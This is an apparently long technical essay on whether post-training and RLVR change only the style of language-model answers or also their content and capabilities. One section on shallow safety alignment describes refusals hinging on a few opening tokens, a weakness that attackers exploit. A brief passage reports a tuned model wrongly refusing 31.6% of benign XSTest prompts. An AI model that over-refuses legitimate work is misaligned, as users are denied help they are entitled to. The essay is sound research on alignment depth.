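$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{align}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{align}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\big]$$

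Here $x_{<t}$ is the query with the answer up to position $t$, and the expectation is over beginnings that the aligned model writes. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a proof of this standard result. Comparing the models on the aligned model's text is therefore legitimate, as long as one adds up the differences instead of averaging them. Even a small average difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 30 over an answer of 300 tokens. The base model then gives a typical aligned answer a probability about $e^{30}$, or ten trillion, times lower than the aligned model does.

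In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter base model writes most of each answer, but the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplies one word whenever the base model's top choice has a low probability. Most of these insertions come early in the answer. They are enough to make the base model's later predictions about as concentrated on a few options as an aligned model's. *Beyond Surface Alignment* attributes this change to a small number of stylistic tokens.

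This supports the weaker version of the style-only claim, because the large model wrote nearly everything and the small one had less knowledge to contribute. It equally supports the objection, because the base model needed another model to supply the early words. An early word can also be part of the answer's content, such as "Yes" or "No" when a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The experiment measured how concentrated the predictions were, not whether the answers had the same content as an aligned model's.

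### A few tokens that change the result

Counting shifted positions gives every token the same weight. Adding "However" at the start of a sentence and adding "not" in the middle each change one token, but only "not" reverses a recommendation. A 100-token answer in which only "not" shifted still counts as 99% unshifted.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of such tokens directly, in models trained with RLVR. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR versions of it, named after their training recipes. DAPO drops the usual penalty for straying from a reference model, while SimpleRL keeps training closer to the base. The researchers scored each position by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

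$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{base}} \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{RL}} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{RL}})$$

which is 0 if the two models predict the same thing and $\log 2$ if they have no possible token in common. On solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

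Part of this sparsity comes from how they computed the divergence. They kept only the most likely tokens at each position, up to a total probability of 70%, to match how the models generate text. If one model gives a token 71% and the other gives it 99%, both keep just that token and the divergence is zero. However, they report that the shifts are still sparse with estimates of the full distributions. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model shifted many more positions, spread over the whole answer, so the sparsity does not hold for post-training in general.

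They then let one model write and replaced its token with a sample from the other model wherever the two diverged strongly. They counted only the replacements that actually changed the token, and raised the allowed number until accuracy reached the other model's level. The results for AIME 2024 were:

| RLVR version | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
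| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RLVR model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | RLVR model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, swapping 13 tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive.

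A right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem differ in content, so a low share of shifted positions does not imply that only the style has changed. Checking whether the shifted tokens look stylistic does not help either. The base model's replacements were mostly sensible and often interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, yet they still led to wrong solutions. The strongly shifted tokens included many common function words, sometimes even "the", although the two models' predictions agreed at most of its occurrences.

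The evidence supports the weaker version of the claim better. At strongly shifted positions, the RLVR model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most probable tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR steers the model onto reasoning paths already accessible to it, but add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter, since the stronger model has more of them.

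Even if a base model can produce each token of a correct solution, it may rarely produce the whole solution. Many different sequences can lead to a correct solution, but the model would still have to make dozens of good choices in a row by chance. The trained model also helped throughout, as in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments, here by determining both where to intervene and what to write. There is no evidence here that the RLVR model passed on the answers, but even a small number of swaps would have been enough to do so. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 38 choices between two tokens can carry 38 bits.

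### Leaving the base model to write alone

Prompting avoids the shared-prefix problem because the base model writes every token of the answer itself. Lin and colleagues designed a prompt for this called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). It starts with general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, adapted from those for Llama 2's chat model. It then gives three example questions with answers, on torturing a friend who stole money, interrogating a suspect lawfully, and types of renewable energy. The researchers wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits, and a closing summary. The answer about torture is a refusal that suggests talking to someone. The prompt has 1,011 tokens and stays the same for every query.

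They tested it on 1,000 queries, 200 of them meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 scored the ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the others for safety. The averages over all six aspects were:

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
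| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With three examples in a plain style and no general instructions, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. Retrieving examples similar to each query raised this to 3.72, still well below URIAL. Style therefore probably matters a lot to these scores, but URIAL's examples also demonstrate a refusal. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 with the plain template to 4.29 with URIAL, and to 4.97 with eight examples, where one of the added examples was about safety. URIAL's hand-written prompt in effect specifies which requests to decline as well as how to write the answers.

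Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. In their own breakdown, open models are weak in coding, mathematics and science, with or without URIAL.

Some of the other evidence in "The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" counts against the style-only claim. When asked whether the Facebook company had changed its name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly named Meta, while Mistral-Instruct said it had not. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which supervised fine-tuning lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, from 42.5 to 30.3. The paper presents these cases as forgetting, which is still a change in content, because the tuned model gives wrong answers where its base version gave right ones.

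### Where prompting falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4, to which OpenAI gave them access. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each task has a follow-up request and GPT-4 grades both answers on a scale up to 10. Four of the nine comparisons were:

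| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version did better on follow-ups in all nine cases, and on first answers in all but the top two rows. Both exceptions were models from the original URIAL study, so its favourable result depended partly on which models were available in 2023. Developers have since put more work into post-training, and the prompt no longer matches its results.

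Format explains some of the gap on follow-ups. URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange, and extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding more examples did little to close the gap, since first-answer scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing three extra examples by trial and error raised the same model's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version, but the search used MT-Bench itself, so the gain would be smaller on new tasks.

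The comparison with tuned models mixes a difference in method with a difference in the amount of data, because the developers used far more data than a prompt can hold. Zhao and colleagues therefore also gave the same examples to both methods. On Mistral 7B v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave nearly identical first-answer scores up to about 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match what prompting achieved with 20 or 30. Although every example had only one exchange, fine-tuning on more examples improved scores on follow-ups, while adding more examples to the prompt lowered them. The researchers suspect that a prompted model imitates the style of its examples too closely. If so, a prompt conveys style well, but fine-tuning on the same data teaches something that generalizes further.

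Another of their experiments separates the style of the examples from their content. They paired each question in the prompt with an answer to a different question of the same kind, such as one coding question with the solution to another, so that the style fit but the content didn't. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.26 with these mismatched examples, 6.95 with the correct ones and 6.25 with none, so style without matching content gave no benefit. However, the mismatch may also have harmed the model by showing it that answers need not fit their questions, in which case the test doesn't isolate the effect of style. Showing only the answers, without the questions, gave 6.83, almost as good as the full prompt, which supports this explanation.

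They also found that much of URIAL's success comes from how the program picks tokens. When it always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, as in the URIAL study, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. The base model's score without examples depended heavily on these settings, while the tuned version scored about the same under all of them. In this case, the base model's most probable continuation was already a decent answer, and tuning made such answers likely even when the program sampled at random.

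These shortfalls do not refute the weaker version of the style-only claim, since someone may still find a better prompt. Equal scores would not confirm it either, because URIAL could match a tuned model's average quality score while giving different advice.

### Comparing the answers themselves

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tried to reproduce the aligned model's answers from the base model. They used the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and two sets of open-ended questions. One set had 434 questions on contested topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and the other had 50 questions from the LIMA dataset that allow several good answers.

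They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either, after removing common words and endings:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two Llama 2 Chat answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on the contested ones. These scores are the natural target, since an imitation can hardly be expected to match the model better than the model matches itself. Prompting the base model with the chat model's answers to other questions brought it closer to the chat model's answers than URIAL's human-written examples did, and choosing examples on similar questions helped further. The best prompt reached 0.33 on the LIMA questions and 0.31 on the contested ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures useful behaviour the base model already had and does not extend it.

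Those two figures depend on generous conditions. The best prompt included a GPT-4 summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. For each question, the researchers also took the closest of five attempts, while the target is an average over pairs of answers. The result shows that a base model can write out an aligned answer when given the main points, but not that it would have chosen those points itself.

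Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether two answers have the same content. The software Lake and colleagues used ignores a standard list of common English words that includes "not", so "do take it" and "do not take it" count as identical. As a check, they had GPT-4 rate 30 answers from each set, with 1 point for matching content and 2 for matching content and format. The averages were 1.73 for the LIMA questions and 1.40 for the contested ones. They call their measures imperfect and caution that larger models may behave differently.

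The first half of their paper compares content without such help. They sampled five answers per question from each model and looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. Most of the omitted information was unhelpful. The chat model's answers were also much longer (about eleven times as long on the contested questions), and a single one often covered points that the base model made only across several answers. This supports the view that alignment filters and combines what the base model already produces.

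They also had GPT-4 classify each answer to a contested question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, and the chat model mostly presented both. Each side could be found among the base model's answers, which is consistent with the weaker version of the style-only claim. The literal version is false, because someone who asks a contested question will usually get a verdict from the base model but not from the chat model.

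## Where style ends: refusals, truthfulness and reasoning

Sorting changes into form and content doesn't show whether the base model could already have supplied the new content. It helps to distinguish three things that alignment might do to an answer, the last two of which match Li and Liu's capability elicitation and capability creation:

- *Form*: the model expresses the same content in other words or another layout.
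- *Selection*: the model more often gives an answer that the base model could already give.
- *New capability*: the model gives an answer that the base model could not give.

Let $p$ be the probability that the base model expresses some content in reply to a prompt, and $q$ the same probability after alignment. If alignment changes only the form of the reply, $q = p$. If $q$ is 90%, training has made the model favor an answer it already gave occasionally when $p$ is 5%, but has created a capability when $p$ is practically zero.

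Whether a probability is "practically zero" depends on the number of attempts allowed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) sets the strictest possible standard, on which training expands a model's capabilities only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly anything meets this standard, because a language model gives every token some probability, so every finite answer eventually appears unless the program cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, researchers have to choose a limit. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about 700,000 attempts to have an even chance of appearing. If training makes that answer common, a researcher who allows 1,000 attempts will call it a new capability, while one who allows ten million will call it selection.

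### Retraining only the last layer

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication. The layers below turn the text so far into a vector $h$, and a final projection matrix $W$ turns $h$ into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything in a base model and trained only a correction to this matrix:

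$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\, h$$

The correction $\Delta W$ is chosen to bring the corrected model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's. Whatever the corrected model can imitate counts as superficial, and the remaining gap counts as deep. Unlike judging shifted tokens by eye, this rule doesn't depend on anyone's impression of which words are stylistic.

The training questions, about 3,100 in all, came from four benchmarks: GSM8K for mathematics, ToxiGen for toxic language, AdvBench for harmful requests, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular falsehoods. The researchers tested on other questions from the same four. For comparison they also ran the base models with the URIAL prompt and trained versions on LIMA's data. The results for Llama 2 were:

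| Model | Mathematics correct | Toxicity score | Harmful answers | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B, URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| 7B, LIMA data | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| 7B, new last layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| 7B Chat (aligned) | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B, URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
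| 13B, LIMA data | 11.4% | 0.91 | 82% | 51% |
| 13B, new last layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B Chat (aligned) | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new last layer matched the chat models on toxicity and harmful requests. In mathematics, it recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B. The share was lower for other models, about 25% for Mistral 7B and 38% for a 3B Qwen model.

Training Llama 2 on LIMA's data raised mathematics scores by 2 points at 7B and 5 at 13B, and truthfulness scores by 8 and 28 points, but both models gave more harmful answers than their base versions. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 examples touch on anything malicious, and a model that has just learned to answer questions directly will probably answer harmful ones too.

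The comparison favours the new last layer because its training set included 421 AdvBench requests and the chat model's responses to them. LIMA's data and the URIAL prompt contain nothing so close to the test. Also, neither safety score penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so a perfect score doesn't show that the corrected model refuses only harmful ones.

### Shallow in location, large in size

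A correction to one layer sounds small. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and $h$ has 4,096 entries in the 7B model and 5,120 in the 13B model, so $\Delta W$ contains

$$32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 32{,}000 \times 5{,}120 = 163{,}840{,}000$$

trainable numbers. The smaller correction is about ten million times the size of the 13-number update with which Morris and colleagues improved mathematics scores, although theirs reached into every layer.

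Chen and colleagues also trained a version that can move between models. It takes the base model's next-token scores, sets all but the highest to zero, and computes a correction from those that remain. As written, their formula uses a matrix with a row and a column for every token, or about a billion entries. When the version trained on the 7B pair was attached to the 13B base model, it raised the mathematics score from 6.6% to 16.8% and reduced harmful answers to zero. "Shallow" therefore describes the location of a change but not the number of parameters involved. Whether head-only training is an efficient test is a separate question.

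The last layer can also change more than style. For each token $v$, the correction adds $\Delta w_v \cdot h$ to the score, where $\Delta w_v$ is that token's row in $\Delta W$. A linear probe does the same calculation, so the correction amounts to 32,000 probes, one for each token. If some direction in $h$ encodes whether a request is harmful, the layer can use it to produce "I cannot". Because this decides whether the model refuses, it counts as selection under the three-way division.

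A different opening also changes what the frozen layers compute next. The corrected model's predictions were almost identical to the chat model's for roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but less close after that.

A remaining gap is equally hard to label. The last layer can only use information that is linearly available in $h$. If the base model represents the right answer nonlinearly, training the last layer won't bring it out, even though the base model already contained it.

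### 694 or 894

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gap with a word problem. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55. The base model adds up the three prices and answers \$203. The chat model works out \$204, \$160 and \$330 and correctly adds them up to \$694. The base model with the new last layer works out the same three products but wrongly adds them up to \$894.

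They attribute the mistake to a lack of deep knowledge, because adding numbers requires combining information from several places in the text. When the base model follows along the chat model's answer, it prefers an 8 where the chat model writes 6, and this one shifted token determines whether the answer is right.

The base model also ignored the quantities when it answered at once, but it got all three products right when its answer began with "To find the total cost". This apparent change in form improved the content because laying out the steps puts each intermediate result in the text, where later layers can use it.

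Whether the 6 reflects selection or new capability depends on how probable the base model considered it, which the example doesn't include. The researchers always took the most probable token. If the base model gives 8 a probability of 50% and 6 a probability of 45%, it will write 894 every time, although with random sampling it would be right nearly half the time. Training that makes 6 more probable than 8 in this case adds no arithmetic ability. If the base model gives 6 a probability of one in ten thousand, the case for a new skill is much stronger.

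In another example, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The chat model answers 540 metres. The corrected base model writes tidy sentences like the chat model's, but leaves out the "3 times a week" and answers 180. The uncorrected base model also answers 180, without the tidy sentences.

### Truthfulness

On TruthfulQA, the last layer recovered nearly the whole gain for the 7B model. Of the four tests, this one looks most like a test of knowledge, but a model can answer wrongly even when it has learned the relevant facts. The 13B base model scores 23% and the 7B base model 34%, though the larger model is unlikely to have learned fewer facts. A base model continues text as its sources might, and many of those sources repeat popular misconceptions. It may also ramble without answering, which lowers the score too. A higher score can therefore come from selecting a true answer that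 the base model had already learned. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a truth direction in the base model still works after post-training.

These results don't support a much stronger conclusion. With 100 test questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between 66% and 68% could easily be due to chance. At 13B, the gap between 55% and 71% is harder to attribute to chance. The last layer was also trained on 717 questions from the same benchmark, nearly all of which contain some kind of trap. A model that habitually contradicts the premise would do well on that benchmark but could do badly on ordinary questions.

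### An opening word that decides the answer

Lin and colleagues counted "sorry" among the stylistic tokens. At the start of a reply to a harmful request, the word usually means the user won't get help.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much a model's safety depends on such openings. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat started its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made the base model's answers begin with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, the longer opening reduced harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%.

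Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions of base and aligned models on a fixed set of harmful texts. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest that it results from a shortcut in training. Even a base model usually continues a refusal once it has begun, so training only has to make the opening likely. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its own answers contain little for further training to correct.

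This makes refusal a clear case of selection. The base model can write all of a refusal except its first words, yet those words completely change what the user gets. But an aligned model must also decide when to refuse, which is harder, and the experiment did not test this. All 330 instructions were harmful, so a program that put an apology before every answer would have done equally well. The changed refusal direction suggests that post-training contributes something to deciding when to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a model trained with ORPO, a form of preference tuning, wrongly refused 31.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. The paper also finds that the way a network encodes refusal depends on the training method, and advises against treating alignment as something a model either has or lacks.

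The safety scores deserve some caution because GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, cites evidence that automated safety judges rely on surface signs such as a refusal phrase. An answer that apologises and then helps might be scored as safe, which would exaggerate the effect of the opening. The zeros in the Llama 2 table may also partly reflect a GPT judge's response to refusal phrases.

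### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Li and Kim (2026) generalise the idea in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, first posted in 2024. They propose that when a model can carry out malicious requests, safety alignment teaches it "the correct reasoning direction and a simple refusal mechanism with reserved options". The reasoning direction is the choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which they treat as sorting requests into two classes. The reserved options are stock refusals.

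*LIMA* proposed the original hypothesis, that alignment teaches formats. Li and Kim instead use "superficial" to describe a decision about what to do. They also assume that the model already has the knowledge and reasoning it needs, which excludes new capabilities. The evidence on refusals fits their hypothesis about selection much better than it fits the style-only claim.

Li and Kim compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with its activations for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. In aligned models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal in every layer. In unaligned models, they were closer to those for the compliant answer. Li and Kim conclude that safety alignment influences the decision at each step of an answer. The distances suggest which way a model leans before it has written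 anything. They are weaker evidence about later steps, where Qi and colleagues found little difference between aligned and base models. Similar activations are also only an indirect sign of what a model will do. Li and Kim acknowledge that their results don't capture everything that safety alignment changes.

They also state an extended version, in which alignment *should* teach a model to make the choice again at every step. This version sets a goal for training rather than describing it, and they remark that "superficial" might be the wrong word for a model that met that goal.

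Later work has tried to get closer to that goal. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, blame superficial alignment on training methods that leave a model to learn the safety decision implicitly, and make the decision an explicit classification task instead. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with a safety reward that a program can check. It reports that the trained model is more likely to use words such as "illegal" early in its answers than a model trained on direct refusals, and interprets this as deeper reasoning about harm. That may be right, but a model can also just learn to put "illegal" in its refusals. Safety behaviour that depends on only a few attention heads tends to be fragile, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that spreading it over more of the network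 makes it more robust without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

### Pass@k and the dispute over reasoning

For reasoning, the question is whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it solve them more reliably. Most of the dispute turns on one measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, write it,

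$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Researchers average this over all problems in a benchmark. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, A and B. Before training, a model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 80% and B in 0.1%.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 55% | 99.7% |
| After training | 40% | 51% | 61% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the untrained model does better with 256 because it almost always solves both problems at least once, while the trained model has nearly lost the ability to solve B.

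Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in almost every comparison. They tested models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using Qwen models of several sizes and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but their starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The AIME problems that the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. In a training run by the team itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 steadily fell.

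A model with hundreds of attempts can get some answers right by guessing, so the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had valid solutions to 5 of the 6 clear cases. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the required tests. But the programming and image experiments started from models that had already had some post-training, so they provide little evidence about base models.

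Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every $k$ they tested. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering a base model could imitate reinforcement learning much better than it could imitate training on another model's solutions.

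### Sampling without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approached the question from the other side. If RLVR only concentrates probability on answers that the base model already finds likely, it should be possible to do the same without training. They sample whole answers $y$ from the power distribution

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model more predictable, has a different effect because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probabilities of 0.2 each. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives the openings weights of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so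 the first is more likely. Lowering the temperature by the same factor squares each opening's total probability, which gives weights of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the second is more likely.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates the distribution step by step. It generates part of an answer, picks a random position in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. After doing this several times, it extends the answer and repeats the process.

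With three small models, this sampling method nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and beat it on a programming benchmark outside the training domain. Pass@k did not fall as it did after RLVR. The sampler gets no feedback on whether an answer is correct, so any gains must come from the base model's probabilities. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

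Power sampling seems to work less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On MATH500 it beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the models trained with RLVR scored a further 10 or 11 points higher. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. The 8,192-token limit on answers may partly explain this, since 22.4% of answers from power sampling ended without a final answer, compared with 12.2% from ordinary sampling. The base models may also be able to produce solutions that power sampling doesn't find. One 4B base model solved 10% of AIME problems per attempt, but 30% within 16 attempts.

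After training, the 4B model began its solutions with "Alright", and its accuracy per attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, over a third of the gain. The word has no mathematical content and, as with "Sorry", its effect comes from what the model writes after it. When the trained model also chose the tokens at later points where the two models disagreed, about 4% of all tokens, accuracy reached 18.4%. Using the base model's top-ranked tokens at those points instead gave only 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the trained model's specific choices.

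### Evidence that RLVR can add something

A fall in average pass@256 doesn't rule out new capabilities, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore examines problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, and finds that a non-trivial fraction became solvable during training. But some would appear to become solvable even without training, because a base model that succeeds in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. More convincingly, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's.

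The usual training procedure makes such gains difficult. GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, this happens more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, to get past the base model's limits.

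The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but not pass@k at larger $k$, while reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that fine-tuning had already trained the model on correct solutions to the same questions, so there was little left to discover through reinforcement learning. But 32 attempts is a small number in this dispute, and the curves that Yue and colleagues measured often crossed at larger $k$.

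Small studies give mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its RLVR version solved 19. In Bangera and Gupta's 1B model, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 128, and the starting point was an early RLVR checkpoint. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge, which may be right for the 94.5% but can't explain the increase. Results from longer training are also mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a training recipe called ProRL kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but levelled off on others.

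Nguyen and colleagues try to reconcile these results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on common digits reduced pass@k, while training on rare ones raised it until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random weights showed no such decline. They report a similar pattern in language models, where RLVR on a mixture of problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones, while training on hard problems extends what the model can solve but makes it somewhat worse at easy ones. On this account, pass@k falls on mathematics benchmarks because the base model already solves most of the problems and has a lot to forget. The base model solves few puzzles of an unfamiliar kind, so it has little to forget and the same training produces a gain.

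## Why evidence for one claim does not establish another

An argument from one of the three claims to another needs a premise that connects them. Six such arguments are possible, and people who make them rarely state the premise.

### What a thousand examples can support

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment is largely about style, a small set of examples should be enough. Their thousand examples worked well, and they write that this "strongly supports the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". They claim support, not proof, and a successful prediction does support a hypothesis. It isn't proof because a small set of examples could also be enough if the hypothesis were false. How strongly the result supports the hypothesis depends on how likely the result would have been in that case.

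Suppose alignment mainly does one of three things: it teaches a style, it selects among answers the base model could already give, or it teaches new knowledge. Someone might start with equal confidence in each. They might expect a thousand examples to succeed with a probability of 80% if alignment teaches style, 80% if it selects answers, and 10% if it teaches knowledge. After the success, Bayes' rule gives

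$$P(\text{style} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1} \approx 47\%$$

so confidence in style rises from 33% to 47%. Confidence in selection rises by exactly as much, and confidence in new knowledge falls to 6%. The inputs are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a similar pattern, because selecting an answer the model already has should be about as easy to learn as a format. *LIMA* is thus fairly good evidence about where a model's abilities come from. It is hardly any evidence that alignment leaves the content of answers alone.

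Training on only a few examples does not show that a model learned only style, because a few examples can teach more than style. A single example can state a fact the model has never seen. LIMA's own training set included 13 partial or full refusals, which were meant to change what the model would do for people.

Later papers often repeat the inference that alignment has a superficial effect because a few examples are enough to achieve it. Lin and colleagues were cautious, writing that success with 1,000 examples suggests the effect of alignment "might be 'superficial'". They called this "indirect support" and looked for direct evidence in the token probabilities. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues were less cautious when describing the dominant view of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They cited the sufficiency of about a thousand samples as "suggesting SFT acts merely as a stylistic steer".

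A small dataset does not by itself show that the model changed very little, which is the other conclusion people draw from it. That conclusion assumes that the number of examples limits how far the weights can move, but the direct limits are the number and size of the training steps. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA in batches of 32, which gives about 31 steps per pass through the data, and kept a version from no later than the tenth pass. Their learning rate started at 0.00001 and fell steadily. Their optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight in LIMA can have moved by much more than 0.002.

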